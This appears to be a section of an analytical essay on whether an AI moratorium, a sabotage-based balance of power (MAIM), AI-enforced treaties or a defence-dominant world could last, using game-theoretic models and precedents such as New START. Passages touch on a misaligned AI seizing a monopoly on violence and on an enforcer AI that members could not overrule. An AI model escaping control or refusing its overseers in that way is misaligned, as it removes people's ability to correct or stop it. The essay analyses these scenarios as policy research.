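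Whether governments would continue this upkeep depends on how much they fear a race. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it as safe as possible. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing to a rival that wins safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, in which case both states suffer a loss of C. A state is more likely to win if it races while its rival pauses.

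Let r be the 15 per cent risk, q the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and σ the uncertainty about what building superintelligence requires. A state does best to pause alongside a pausing rival when

C ≥ (W/r)(1 − e^(−r/σ))q − 1,

and to pause even against a racing rival when

C ≥ ((1 − r)W/r)(e^(r/σ) − 1)q − 1.

For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1, q = 0.5) with σ at 0.1, these thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. If losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, both states race. Above 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. In between, each state does best by doing what it expects its rival to do, so whether they pause depends on whether they trust each other to. Katzke and Futerman had already argued that a race to superintelligence has this structure.

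A fourth outcome is possible when one state is ahead. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both states make the same choice, and C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader has enough of an advantage to be careful, while the laggard has little chance of winning unless it neglects safety.

The model shows that a moratorium can be in a state's interest, contrary to a common claim. It gives less support to a permanent ban, because the pause it describes is a delay that ends with one state safely building superintelligence. Under a permanent ban, neither state would ever get superintelligence, so racing might be more tempting than these thresholds suggest. The authors also note that states in the model choose only once, while real governments could reconsider every year, and that more countries would probably make a stable pause less likely.

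The model does suggest how a pause could become less stable over time. Suppose C is 3. With σ at 0.2, the upper threshold is about 2.2, so both states pause without needing to trust each other. As researchers learn what superintelligence requires, σ falls. At 0.1, the upper threshold is 8.9, and the same states pause only if each trusts the other. Safety research makes racing less dangerous, but it can also make a pause harder to sustain. If it cut the risk of racing from 15 to 5 per cent, with σ at 0.1, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.9, and states that put C at 2, which might have cooperated before, would certainly race.

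In practice, a moratorium depends on how dangerous leaders think racing is. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived danger is rising, citing open letters, new AI safety institutes and a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans said AI threatens humanity's future. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how heads of government weigh the danger against military advantage. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a later essay on their paper from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still think racing is worth the risk.

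### The likely decay path

The moratorium would probably begin to decay when algorithms improve and the treaty's council takes a few years to agree on a lower limit because legal users object. In the meantime, smaller clusters become dangerous, so inspectors have more places to search and take longer to find a cheat. In the repeated game, this raises the discovery time k. The temptation T also rises, because a secret project now costs less and gets further. Eventually one government starts its own programme as insurance, and the ban unravels like the thirty-year moratorium.

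This would not happen if progress were slow enough for the council to keep up, or if the limit were set very low from the start. The more the ban restricts research as well as training, the more likely it is to last, but research is the hardest thing for inspectors to check.

### How long restraint has lasted before

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a treaty. Their moratorium had no inspectors and no legal force. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume, though he promised to give notice first. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 with a series that must have taken months to prepare, and the United States followed two weeks later.

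If one side broke an AI moratorium, the other would probably follow, as happened with nuclear testing. Nuclear tests could be detected by their fallout or seismic waves, but a training run produces neither. Neither side gained a decisive advantage from resuming nuclear tests, so they could return to negotiation, and in 1963 they banned all tests except those underground. If an AI moratorium broke down, one side might gain such an advantage before they could negotiate another.

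The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, shows how long a breach can stay hidden. It has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a vast weapons programme, much of it through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than sixty people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, fourteen years after the convention took effect. The thousand hidden chips would need less than fourteen years even if algorithms improved by only 1.3x a year. With the original payoffs from the repeated game, a government that expected to stay hidden for fourteen years would comply only if it valued next year at no less than 95 per cent of this one.

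This concealment is a close precedent for AI, since forbidden work on biological weapons and on AI can both look like ordinary science. The convention's survival is a weaker precedent, because few governments think advanced AI has little military use. The United States did not restart its biological weapons programme when it learned of the Soviet one, but it had given up the weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because its officials saw little military use for them.

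In the most recent case, the AI company Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause the development of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It removed that pledge in February 2026, less than two and a half years later. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

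Anthropic changed its policy openly, and no rival had promised anything in return, so the episode is weak evidence about how well a treaty with inspectors and penalties would hold. It is better evidence about a pause that leaves out capable developers. If a moratorium left out even one country able to build advanced AI, the participating countries would face similar pressure every year.

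## A balance of power: how it slides back into racing

Unlike a moratorium, a balance of power lets every country have the most advanced AI, as long as none gets far enough ahead to overpower the rest. Governments would probably find this easier to accept. But they would have to stay roughly level while the technology that decides their strength changes quickly, and a country that falls behind has a reason to act before the gap widens.

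The usual model is the nuclear balance between the United States and the Soviet Union. It held largely because neither side could destroy all of the other's weapons in a first strike, so an attacker could expect devastating retaliation. But a country that loses a race to superintelligence may be left unable to retaliate.

### How mutual sabotage would work

The best-known proposal for an AI balance of power is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former head of Google), and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI).

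The argument starts with what a country might do if it alone had superintelligence. It might invent weapons that no rival could counter, perhaps including a way to neutralise nuclear arsenals. Its rivals could not rely on a promise of restraint, because nobody could enforce it afterwards. If the country lost control of its AI instead, the rivals would be in danger too. Either way, they have good reason to stop the project before it succeeds.

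Each country therefore threatens to sabotage any rival project that comes too close. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney ranks the possible attacks by severity. The mildest are cyberattacks on training runs and covert damage to data centres, such as paying criminals to cut cables. The more severe ones are assassinations of leading researchers, missile strikes and, at the extreme, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across a continent. Delaney thinks the milder attacks are much more likely.

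To make such threats sensibly, a country has to know where its rivals' large data centres are, what is running in them, and how far behind it would be if the work succeeded. Above all, it has to watch for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement, because that could turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains why the threats might work. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground. Most AI companies have lax security, and a powerful state could cut off the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and money that a racing country needs for research. A government gains little by racing to build superintelligence if it expects its rivals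 to wreck the attempt.

Unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM relies on prevention rather than retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme before it produces a weapon. The threat can therefore deter even if the victim would never learn who attacked it.

MAIM would need a lot of upkeep. Governments would have to discuss red lines, agree on escalation steps, accept inspections and avoid protecting their data centres too well. Hendrycks and Khoja also present it as temporary. They hope it can hold off a destabilising project for some years, until states can move to a form of deterrence that they can verify.

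### Hidden projects, red lines and dispersed compute

In a nuclear attack, the target can see missiles coming and usually knows who launched them. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (Wildeford and Delaney) argues that rivals would lack such clear evidence about an AI project. The project might run in a concealed data centre or across many scattered ones. Even a rival that could see the buildings would struggle to judge how dangerous the AI inside was.

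Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspection. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, a defender of the proposal adds that governments might agree to keep their computing power centralised to preserve the balance.

These replies make MAIM look better than an unrestrained race, but they don't show that it would last. Better algorithms would weaken it in the same way they weaken a moratorium, by shrinking the projects that rivals have to find. The leading developer might always want the largest data centres, but a country trying to catch up in secret would not.

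AI development also has no equivalent of a missile launch, because a country can enlarge its training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seems to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion is a workable red line, and that vague threats can deter too. American generals have never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. And if a country misreads its rivals' limits, the rivals can make them clear through minor sabotage.

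Recursion may be harder to identify than this suggests. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the large role of AI coding agents in AI engineering as arguably an early stage of it. If AI takes over a little more of the research every month, a rival has to decide in which month to attack. The rival might also have very little time. David Abecassis warns in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that a recursion could take only days or weeks, though Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections of months to years.

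The penalty may also be too small. Sabotage mostly takes away a project that the country would otherwise have had to give up voluntarily, so a country that tries and fails may be little worse off than one that never tried. Abecassis and a group of RAND researchers led by Iskander Rehman both raise this objection. Let G be what a country would gain by a successful dash, compared with restraint, and L what it would lose if rivals sabotaged the attempt. It holds back only if the chance of sabotage succeeding is at least

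G/(G + L).

If G is 10 and L is 5 (invented values), sabotage has to succeed at least 67 per cent of the time to deter the country. If L is 1, it has to succeed at least 91 per cent of the time, and if L is zero, it has to succeed every time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the country would also have to pay to protect its project and would face further escalation, both of which raise L. They doubt that any state would go ahead under those conditions.

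But escalation is dangerous for the country that threatens it. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer risking American domination to risking nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments come to see a bid for superintelligence as close to an act of war. They point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930.

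In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) consider a balance of power dangerously unstable if it rests only on the threat of a missile strike, as it would if AI projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage.

Delaney gives rough odds for the argument, assuming the United States leads. He puts a 70 per cent chance on China expecting an American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 per cent chance on China then delaying American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance on the United States backing down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. A six-month delay is much less than a lasting balance, and Delaney treats durability as a separate question that depends mainly on verification.

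### Why a declining power may attack first

Even if every project were visible, a shift in power could break the balance. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell have shown how such shifts can cause a war that leaves both sides worse off when the rising country cannot commit to treating its rival well later.

Suppose two countries compete for a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. They can divide it peacefully or fight over it. Fighting costs each of them 0.1, and the winner keeps the prize for good. One country would win a war now with probability 0.8, but its rival's AI is improving faster, and by the second period its chance will be only 0.2. (All these figures are invented.) If it fights now, it can expect

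0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5.

If the country waits, its rival can give it at most the whole prize, worth 1, in the first period. In the second period the rival has to offer only what the country could get by fighting then, which is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.1, so the country attacks.

Both sides would prefer a bargain to fighting at once. If the rising country gave up the whole prize now and 0.6 of it later, the declining country would get 1.6 instead of 1.5, and the rising country would get 0.4 instead of 0.3. But in the second period the rising country could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting, so it would break the promise. Even if the declining country bargained harder, the rising country would fight rather than concede more than 0.3 in that period. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.3 to the declining country, less than the 1.5 it would get by fighting at once.

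If the declining country's chance of winning fell only to 0.7, waiting could give it 1 + 0.7 − 0.1 = 1.6, and peace would be possible. With these payoffs, the dividing line is a 0.6 chance of winning in the second period. A balance of power can survive a gradual shift, but a large and sudden one gives the declining side a reason to strike early.

Peace is easier to keep when war would bring greater losses. If the losses from fighting exceeded 0.6, the declining country would wait even if it expected to get nothing in the second period. The losses from a nuclear war would be far greater, which helps explain why nuclear powers have tolerated large changes in one another's strength. They might be less tolerant if they expected a rival's AI to make their own arsenals useless, because waiting would then risk their survival.

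*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar comparison using a model of brinkmanship. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

V = (I + (1 − π)D)/π,

where I is the cost of acting, D is the damage from retaliation, and π is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before they can be used. If I is 1 and D is 100 (again invented), V is 102 when π is one half and 910 when π is one in ten. The race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, has no such brake in this model. The loser can't retaliate and ends up with almost nothing. If the winner's AI escapes control, the loser suffers as well, so it gains no safety by staying out of the race.

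Katzke and Futerman argue that a country can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, can't see the project, or think they might win themselves. Otherwise a rival might try a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, hoping to remove the leader's advantage without starting a nuclear war.

### Would AI shift power that far?

Fearon himself doubts that reaching AGI first would bring a sudden military advantage large enough to justify a headlong race or a preventive attack. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that nuclear powers would remain vulnerable to one another even if one of them had superintelligence. A country can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks. If a rival built a perfect missile shield, the country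 could still smuggle small bombs into the rival's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. For a disarming first strike to work, an enormous number of things would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse it.

Fearon's argument is persuasive about AI that has to work with incomplete information and through ordinary factories and armies. It is weaker for more extreme possibilities, such as an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders. Fearon says he isn't sure what anyone could do about that, though he doubts nuclear weapons would then be the most urgent problem.

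Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, points out that a government might also attack because it expects a rival to gain the ability to launch a disarming strike, even if such a strike is impossible. Rendall and colleagues say leaders might still hold back, because many are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and starting a war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research is hard to imagine. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think leaders would be especially likely to take such a risk if they could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself.

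Some researchers at RAND would rely less on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

This emphasis on resilience conflicts with MAIM, which requires countries to leave their AI projects exposed. The choice between them depends largely on whether Fearon is right. If no AI project could overcome nuclear deterrence, protecting the projects would give rivals less reason to attack, with little loss of security. If a project could overcome it, protection might remove the only way to stop that project in time.

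### Can a cold war last for ever?

David Matolcsi, who works at the European AI Office but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in 2026 that the world will probably become unipolar within our lifetime. He expects a victorious country, a peaceful coalition or a misaligned AI to establish something like a worldwide monopoly on violence. Otherwise, hostile powers would have to keep pointing missiles at one another forever while building better and better AI. For that to last, either no power could ever get far enough ahead to disarm the others, or every power that did would have to choose not to. He thinks this is possible but unlikely.

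If that monopoly would be permanent, a balance with a constant yearly risk of falling into it must eventually end for good. But dominance can fade, as American dominance has. Matolcsi himself says the world is much less unipolar now than in 2000, though he expects AI to create a more stable kind of dominance.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, suspects that unipolarity seems natural partly because centralised solutions are easier to imagine. Another participant in the debate observed that systems with many competitors have lasted a long time among sovereign states and even among plankton. Someone replied with the example of the Holy Roman Empire, which contained about 300 sovereign states at the Peace of Westphalia in 1648. Only about seven states occupy the same territory today, and nearly all of them belong to the European Union and NATO.

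That was substantial consolidation, but it stopped well short of one state. Elsewhere the number of states has grown, largely because empires broke up, and the United Nations has gone from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now. The long life of the European state system is also weaker evidence for a lasting AI balance than it appears. The system survived the Napoleonic Wars and two world wars, although Poland disappeared from the map for more than a century. But a balance between countries with superintelligence might not survive even one general war.

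### Russell's failed prediction

In 1951, Bertrand Russell made a forecast much like Matolcsi's. He expected that by the end of the century, unless something unforeseen happened, humanity would be extinct, would have fallen back into barbarism after an enormous loss of life, or would live under a single world government. He did not think the balance between the Soviet Union and the West could continue. But it lasted until the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and none of his three outcomes had happened by 2000.

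Matolcsi thinks Russell's main mistake was to expect technology to keep accelerating. In 2000 hydrogen bombs were still the most powerful weapons, and nobody had a reliable defence against long-range missiles. He argues that Russell's prediction will come true if AI brings back rapid technological change.

A critic replied that the technological slowdown is usually dated to the 1970s, and that nuclear weapons became far more powerful after 1951. Russell had also expected war as soon as the Soviet Union had a large stock of atomic bombs, whether or not technology advanced further. The critic thought it more likely that missiles were inherently hard to stop and that the superpowers co-operated better than Russell expected, for example by limiting their defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

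Matolcsi accepted that attitudes mattered too. In the 1950s, politicians on both sides talked about winning a nuclear war, but they later came to see it as unwinnable. He thinks they changed their minds because nobody found an effective defence. Another participant suggested that Russell was partly right, since the United States dominated the world in 2000. Matolcsi disagreed, because even then the United States could not have used force against a Chinese AI programme without risking nuclear war.

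If slow technological change preserved the nuclear balance, rapid progress in AI is a bad sign. If leaders had to learn that nuclear war was unwinnable, they might learn the same about a race to superintelligence, but without an example like Hiroshima. The 1972 treaty is only partly encouraging. It deliberately kept both superpowers vulnerable, as MAIM would, and it lasted thirty years before the United States withdrew.

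The balance may also have survived partly by luck. Matolcsi puts the chance that the world would have had a nuclear war or something like a world government by 2000 at about 50 per cent. That matches a constant risk of 1.4 per cent a year, at which a balance would last forty-nine years about half the time. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would last that long about 95 per cent of the time. Survival is therefore less than twice as likely at the lower risk, so it does not rule out the higher one. At 1.4 per cent a year, the chance of lasting three centuries would be less than 2 per cent.

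### New START and the US–China talks

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. President Trump turned down an extension and called for a new treaty. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

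The treaty's expiry did not end nuclear deterrence, because each country could still destroy the other. But the limits on warheads lasted only as long as governments kept renewing them. An AI balance would be more like those limits than like deterrence. It would depend on inspection and restraint, since a country that lost the race might not be able to retaliate.

The United States and China have only begun to discuss AI. After Trump met President Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). The next exchange is due by November. *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The incident channel might stop a false alarm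 from growing into a crisis, but neither the channel nor the dialogue by itself commits either country to limits or inspections.

Limits would be harder to check than those in New START, whose inspectors could count missiles and warheads. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues' volume, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so intertwined that inspectors would have to examine a country's military and economic secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example by requiring distinct hardware. This could help governments judge one another's armed forces, but it might not reveal that a civilian laboratory was close to superintelligence.

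### The slide back into racing

A balance based on mutual sabotage would probably start to decay because of sensible precautions. AI companies improve their security to keep out criminals, which also makes it harder for rival governments to spy on their projects or disrupt them. As algorithms improve, more of the work moves to smaller sites that nobody is watching. Each government knows its rivals may be further ahead than they appear, so it speeds up its own research as a precaution.

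Meanwhile, sabotage becomes less likely to work. In the earlier example with G at 10 and L at 5, it deters only if it succeeds at least 67 per cent of the time. If its chance of success started at 80 per cent and fell by five percentage points a year, it would stop deterring after three years, even if no country changed its goals or broke an agreement.

Countries that expect to keep up will then race. Those that expect to fall far behind have the same reason to attack as the declining country in the two-period example. Hendrycks and Khoja mention that Russia might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' AI or stealing their best models. An attack could slow a rival, but it would also encourage every country to hide and protect its next project, so the balance probably wouldn't recover from a serious disturbance.

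A balance of power would last longer if countries that fell behind could catch up quickly, and theft might even help them do so. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a leading American model if it wanted to, which would keep the capability gap small and give China less reason to attack. But stronger security would gradually close off this route too, and Delaney notes that China might not have enough computing power to compete even with the same models.

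### Treaties that AI enforces

The declining country in the two-period example would not need to attack if its rival could make a binding promise to hand over 0.6 of the prize later. AI might make such a promise enforceable. In a modest version that Delaney considers, the United States would train its AI systems never to help overthrow a foreign government, and to block any attempt to build a new AI without the same rule. China would have to be able to verify that the United States had done this, and American leaders might not want to accept such a strict limit on their own power.

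Matolcsi describes a much stronger version, in which the major powers would jointly give AI systems enough military force to stop anyone from building superintelligence or invading another member. A country that tried to leave the agreement and shut down the surveillance on its territory would fail. The arrangement would continue until an agreed condition was met, such as all the major powers voting to end it.

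Whether this is still a balance of power depends on who can stop the AI. If any member can withdraw and rearm, the balance remains, and so does the commitment problem. If the members can stop the AI only by acting together, they have created a shared monopoly. If the AI could refuse even a unanimous order, it would be a sovereign AI.

In Matolcsi's version, the members formally share a monopoly, but they could never enforce it, because the AI has to be strong enough to defeat them. Their unanimous vote would end the arrangement only if the AI chose to obey. He thinks peacekeeping is a narrow enough task that AI systems of roughly human ability could do it after some years of testing, though he accepts that handing over so much power would require great trust.

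Moving from a balance to a shared monopoly would also be dangerous. As the members handed over their weapons, any country disarming faster than the others would have a reason to strike while it still could. Disarming in small, matched steps would reduce this danger, just as a fall to 0.7 in the two-period example still allows peace. Some of the nine nuclear-armed states might also refuse to join. Matolcsi expects the coalition would then have to disable their weapons or defend against them, so those countries would face a monopoly from the start.

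An AI-enforced treaty could outlast MAIM because it would not depend on several governments deciding every year to hold back. But its members would have to worry about who might capture their single enforcer.

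## A defence-dominant world: how an offensive breakthrough can end it

A defence-dominant world would not need an enforcer, because most attacks would fail or leave the attacker worse off. In the repeated game, the temptation T would fall below the reward R, so even a very impatient government would leave its neighbours alone. While it lasted, this would be the most obviously self-enforcing of the end states. But it depends on what people know how to build, so a single invention could end it.

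### How cheap defence has to be

The political scientist Robert Jervis suggested comparing attack with defence by what each side gets for its spending, or by how much a country gains by moving first. Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann later argued for treating the advantage of moving first separately. They define the offence-defence balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If a defender has spent $1 million and an attacker would need $3 million to win, the balance is three to one.

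Defence is cheaper whenever this ratio is above one, but that may not be enough for safety. At three to one, a country can hold off a rival that spends twice as much, but not one that spends five times as much. The ratio also has to be favourable for every kind of attack that could cause a catastrophe, because a country that nobody could invade might still lose most of its people to an engineered virus.

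### Defensive acceleration

In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin proposes "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technologies that protect more than they harm, and to choose those that don't hand more power to a central authority. He thinks these aims support each other because democratic and decentralised societies do best where defence is easy, as in Switzerland. Where attack is easy, he expects a war of all against all, followed by rule by the strongest.

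The older idea, differential technology development, is mainly about the order in which inventions arrive. Nick Bostrom proposed it in 2002, and Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed it further in 2022. Even if people eventually invent both a cheap machine for making viruses and a fast way of making vaccines, many lives may depend on which comes first.

Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has already stopped two earlier outbreaks. This time the virus gets further, but air filters slow it down, pocket testers detect it from a single breath, and hospitals can make a vaccine from open-source instructions within weeks. About 60 per cent of people wear masks when their tester beeps and stay at home if infected. The virus disappears in two months without a lockdown order.

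This defence works only if enough people keep taking part. Suppose, for illustration, that each infected person would normally infect four others, and cleaner air cuts that to two. If 60 per cent of infected people stay at home and infect nobody, the average number of people each infected person infects falls to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. If only 40 per cent stay at home, the average is 1.2 and the outbreak grows.

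The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people working on AI safety, who said that AI as capable as humans might be three years away and superintelligence three years after that, which would leave too little time to build these defences. He replied that he would start with legal liability for harm. If that wasn't enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. One way would be to build industrial AI chips that stop working unless three international bodies all sign a weekly authorisation.

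Buterin would therefore keep a short moratorium in reserve. It could give defenders time to catch up, but like other moratoriums it would weaken as algorithms improved, because the 1 to 10 per cent of the world's computing power still available could do more.

### More spending can help attackers first and defenders later

A balance that favours defence today may not do so when both sides have more money or better tools. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) study this in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, and one of their examples is the search for software flaws. An attacker who finds a flaw that the defender has missed has a "zero day", a way in that nobody is guarding against. If the system has N flaws, the attacker has looked hard enough to find A of them and the defender D, the expected number of zero days is

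min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D))/N.

When attacker and defender both search harder for flaws, the extra effort helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides search equally hard. If each finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days, because the defender will probably have found a different flaw. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. After that the number falls, because the defender has found most of the flaws, and it reaches zero when each side finds all ten.

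But an attacker often needs only one way in. The last column of this table gives the chance that the attacker has at least one zero day, if each side finds exactly the stated number of flaws at random.

| Flaws each side finds | Expected zero days | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% |
| 8 | 1.6 | 98% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

Defenders are gaining from the sixth flaw onwards if we measure by the average, but they gain very little if we measure by the chance of a break-in, until they find the last flaw.

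Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because attackers can go around it, but a complete wall may be very hard to get past. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany invaded through the gap. France might have done better if both countries had been able to spend twice as much.

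The pattern appears only if defenders can eventually cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that defenders could do this against missiles, because interceptors would get in one another's way. If a defender has one interceptor for every missile and each works 90 per cent of the time, on average one missile gets through in an attack of ten, and a hundred get through in an attack of a thousand. Garfinkel and Dafoe think swarms of defensive drones might do better, since drones can hover and coordinate.

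AI will probably make it much easier for everyone to find software flaws. In this model, that helps attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe add that different AI tools might tend to find the same flaws, which would help defenders at every stage.

Their simple model leaves out new flaws, which programmers add all the time. As an invented example, suppose programmers add ten flaws a year, and each year defenders find and fix 90 per cent of all the flaws present. About one flaw would remain at the end of a typical year. If defenders fixed only half, about ten would remain. So even after defenders win, they have to keep working at nearly the same pace, and a modest cut in effort can undo most of what they achieved.

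### Has the balance been stable so far?

Tabarrok (2023) is less worried in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*. Debate about the essay has centred on a graph of conflict deaths over the centuries, which shows no obvious long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons.

The reply *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* accepts that the lack of a trend suggests some kind of stability, but objects that deaths in conflict don't measure the balance. For example, no country since 1945 has had a reliable defence against a large nuclear attack, but nuclear weapons have killed nobody in war in that time, the same death toll as if defence had been perfect.

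Another optimistic argument is that the balance corrects itself. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense Defense Balance* compares fears of the balance being badly upset to predictions that civilisation would collapse as oil ran out. When oil became expensive, people had reason to find more of it and use less. In the same way, successful attacks give people reason to spend more on defence.

This describes ordinary cybercrime reasonably well, because a company that loses data can buy better security afterwards. It works less well for a danger that could do most of its damage the first time. Rising prices gave the oil market years of warning, but an engineered pandemic might give a few weeks, and better vaccines developed afterwards would not help the people it had already killed.

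### Drawing from the urn

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided one through luck. For example, an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, any bright student could have destroyed a city, and governments could not have controlled such common materials.

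He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems. People also have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

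Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A vulnerability can close if someone invents an affordable protection, but it is permanent if no protection is possible. The survival of a defence-dominant world that keeps inventing therefore depends on one of two conditions: either there is no technology left to discover that would by default destroy the civilisation that invents it, or a protection always arrives in time.

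Suppose the world will invent 200 important new technologies, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of defeating all existing defences. The chance that none of them does is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. At 0.1 per cent each, it would be about 82 per cent, and at 2 per cent each, less than 2 per cent.

Nobody knows the true rate, and averaging the chance of survival over the possible rates gives a higher figure than using the average rate. If 0.1 per cent and 0.9 per cent were equally likely, the average would still be 0.5 per cent, but the chance of surviving all 200 draws would be about 49 per cent instead of 37 per cent. The number of draws matters more than their pace, but if AI compressed a century of invention into ten years, defenders would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new technology, which would probably make each draw more dangerous.

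### Would the draws ever end?

If new inventions kept arriving for ever, each with the same chance of giving attackers the advantage, a defence-dominant world would eventually fail. Will MacAskill argues in an essay for Forethought that important inventions would run out at technological maturity. If defence still had the advantage then, a balance among many powers could last indefinitely. He concedes that earlier periods of defence dominance were temporary. Castles and trenches both favoured defenders until attackers found ways past them.

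At technological maturity, no new inventions would remain to upset the balance between attack and defence, but by then people would have invented every technology that by default destroys the civilisation that develops it. If the complete set of technologies favours attack, the world would be permanently vulnerable instead of permanently safe. MacAskill shows that defence dominance could become permanent, but not that this is more likely than permanent vulnerability. People would also have to survive the inventions that come before maturity, and he expects AI to compress many of them into a few years or decades.

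He thinks settling space might provide the permanent advantage. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever settles one could keep it indefinitely. In *war in space*, Rob Wiblin explains why this might be so, using an analysis by the AI researcher Beren Millidge. Millidge imagines a war between two neighbouring galaxies, each with a technologically mature civilisation that uses the energy of all its stars.

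The attacker could combine its stars' energy into a laser of about 10³⁵ watts. Blowing the Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the laser could do it in roughly a thousandth of a second, without warning. But the attacker would see its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would need another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam could hit a planet on a predictable orbit, but would almost certainly miss a habitat that had been changing course at random.

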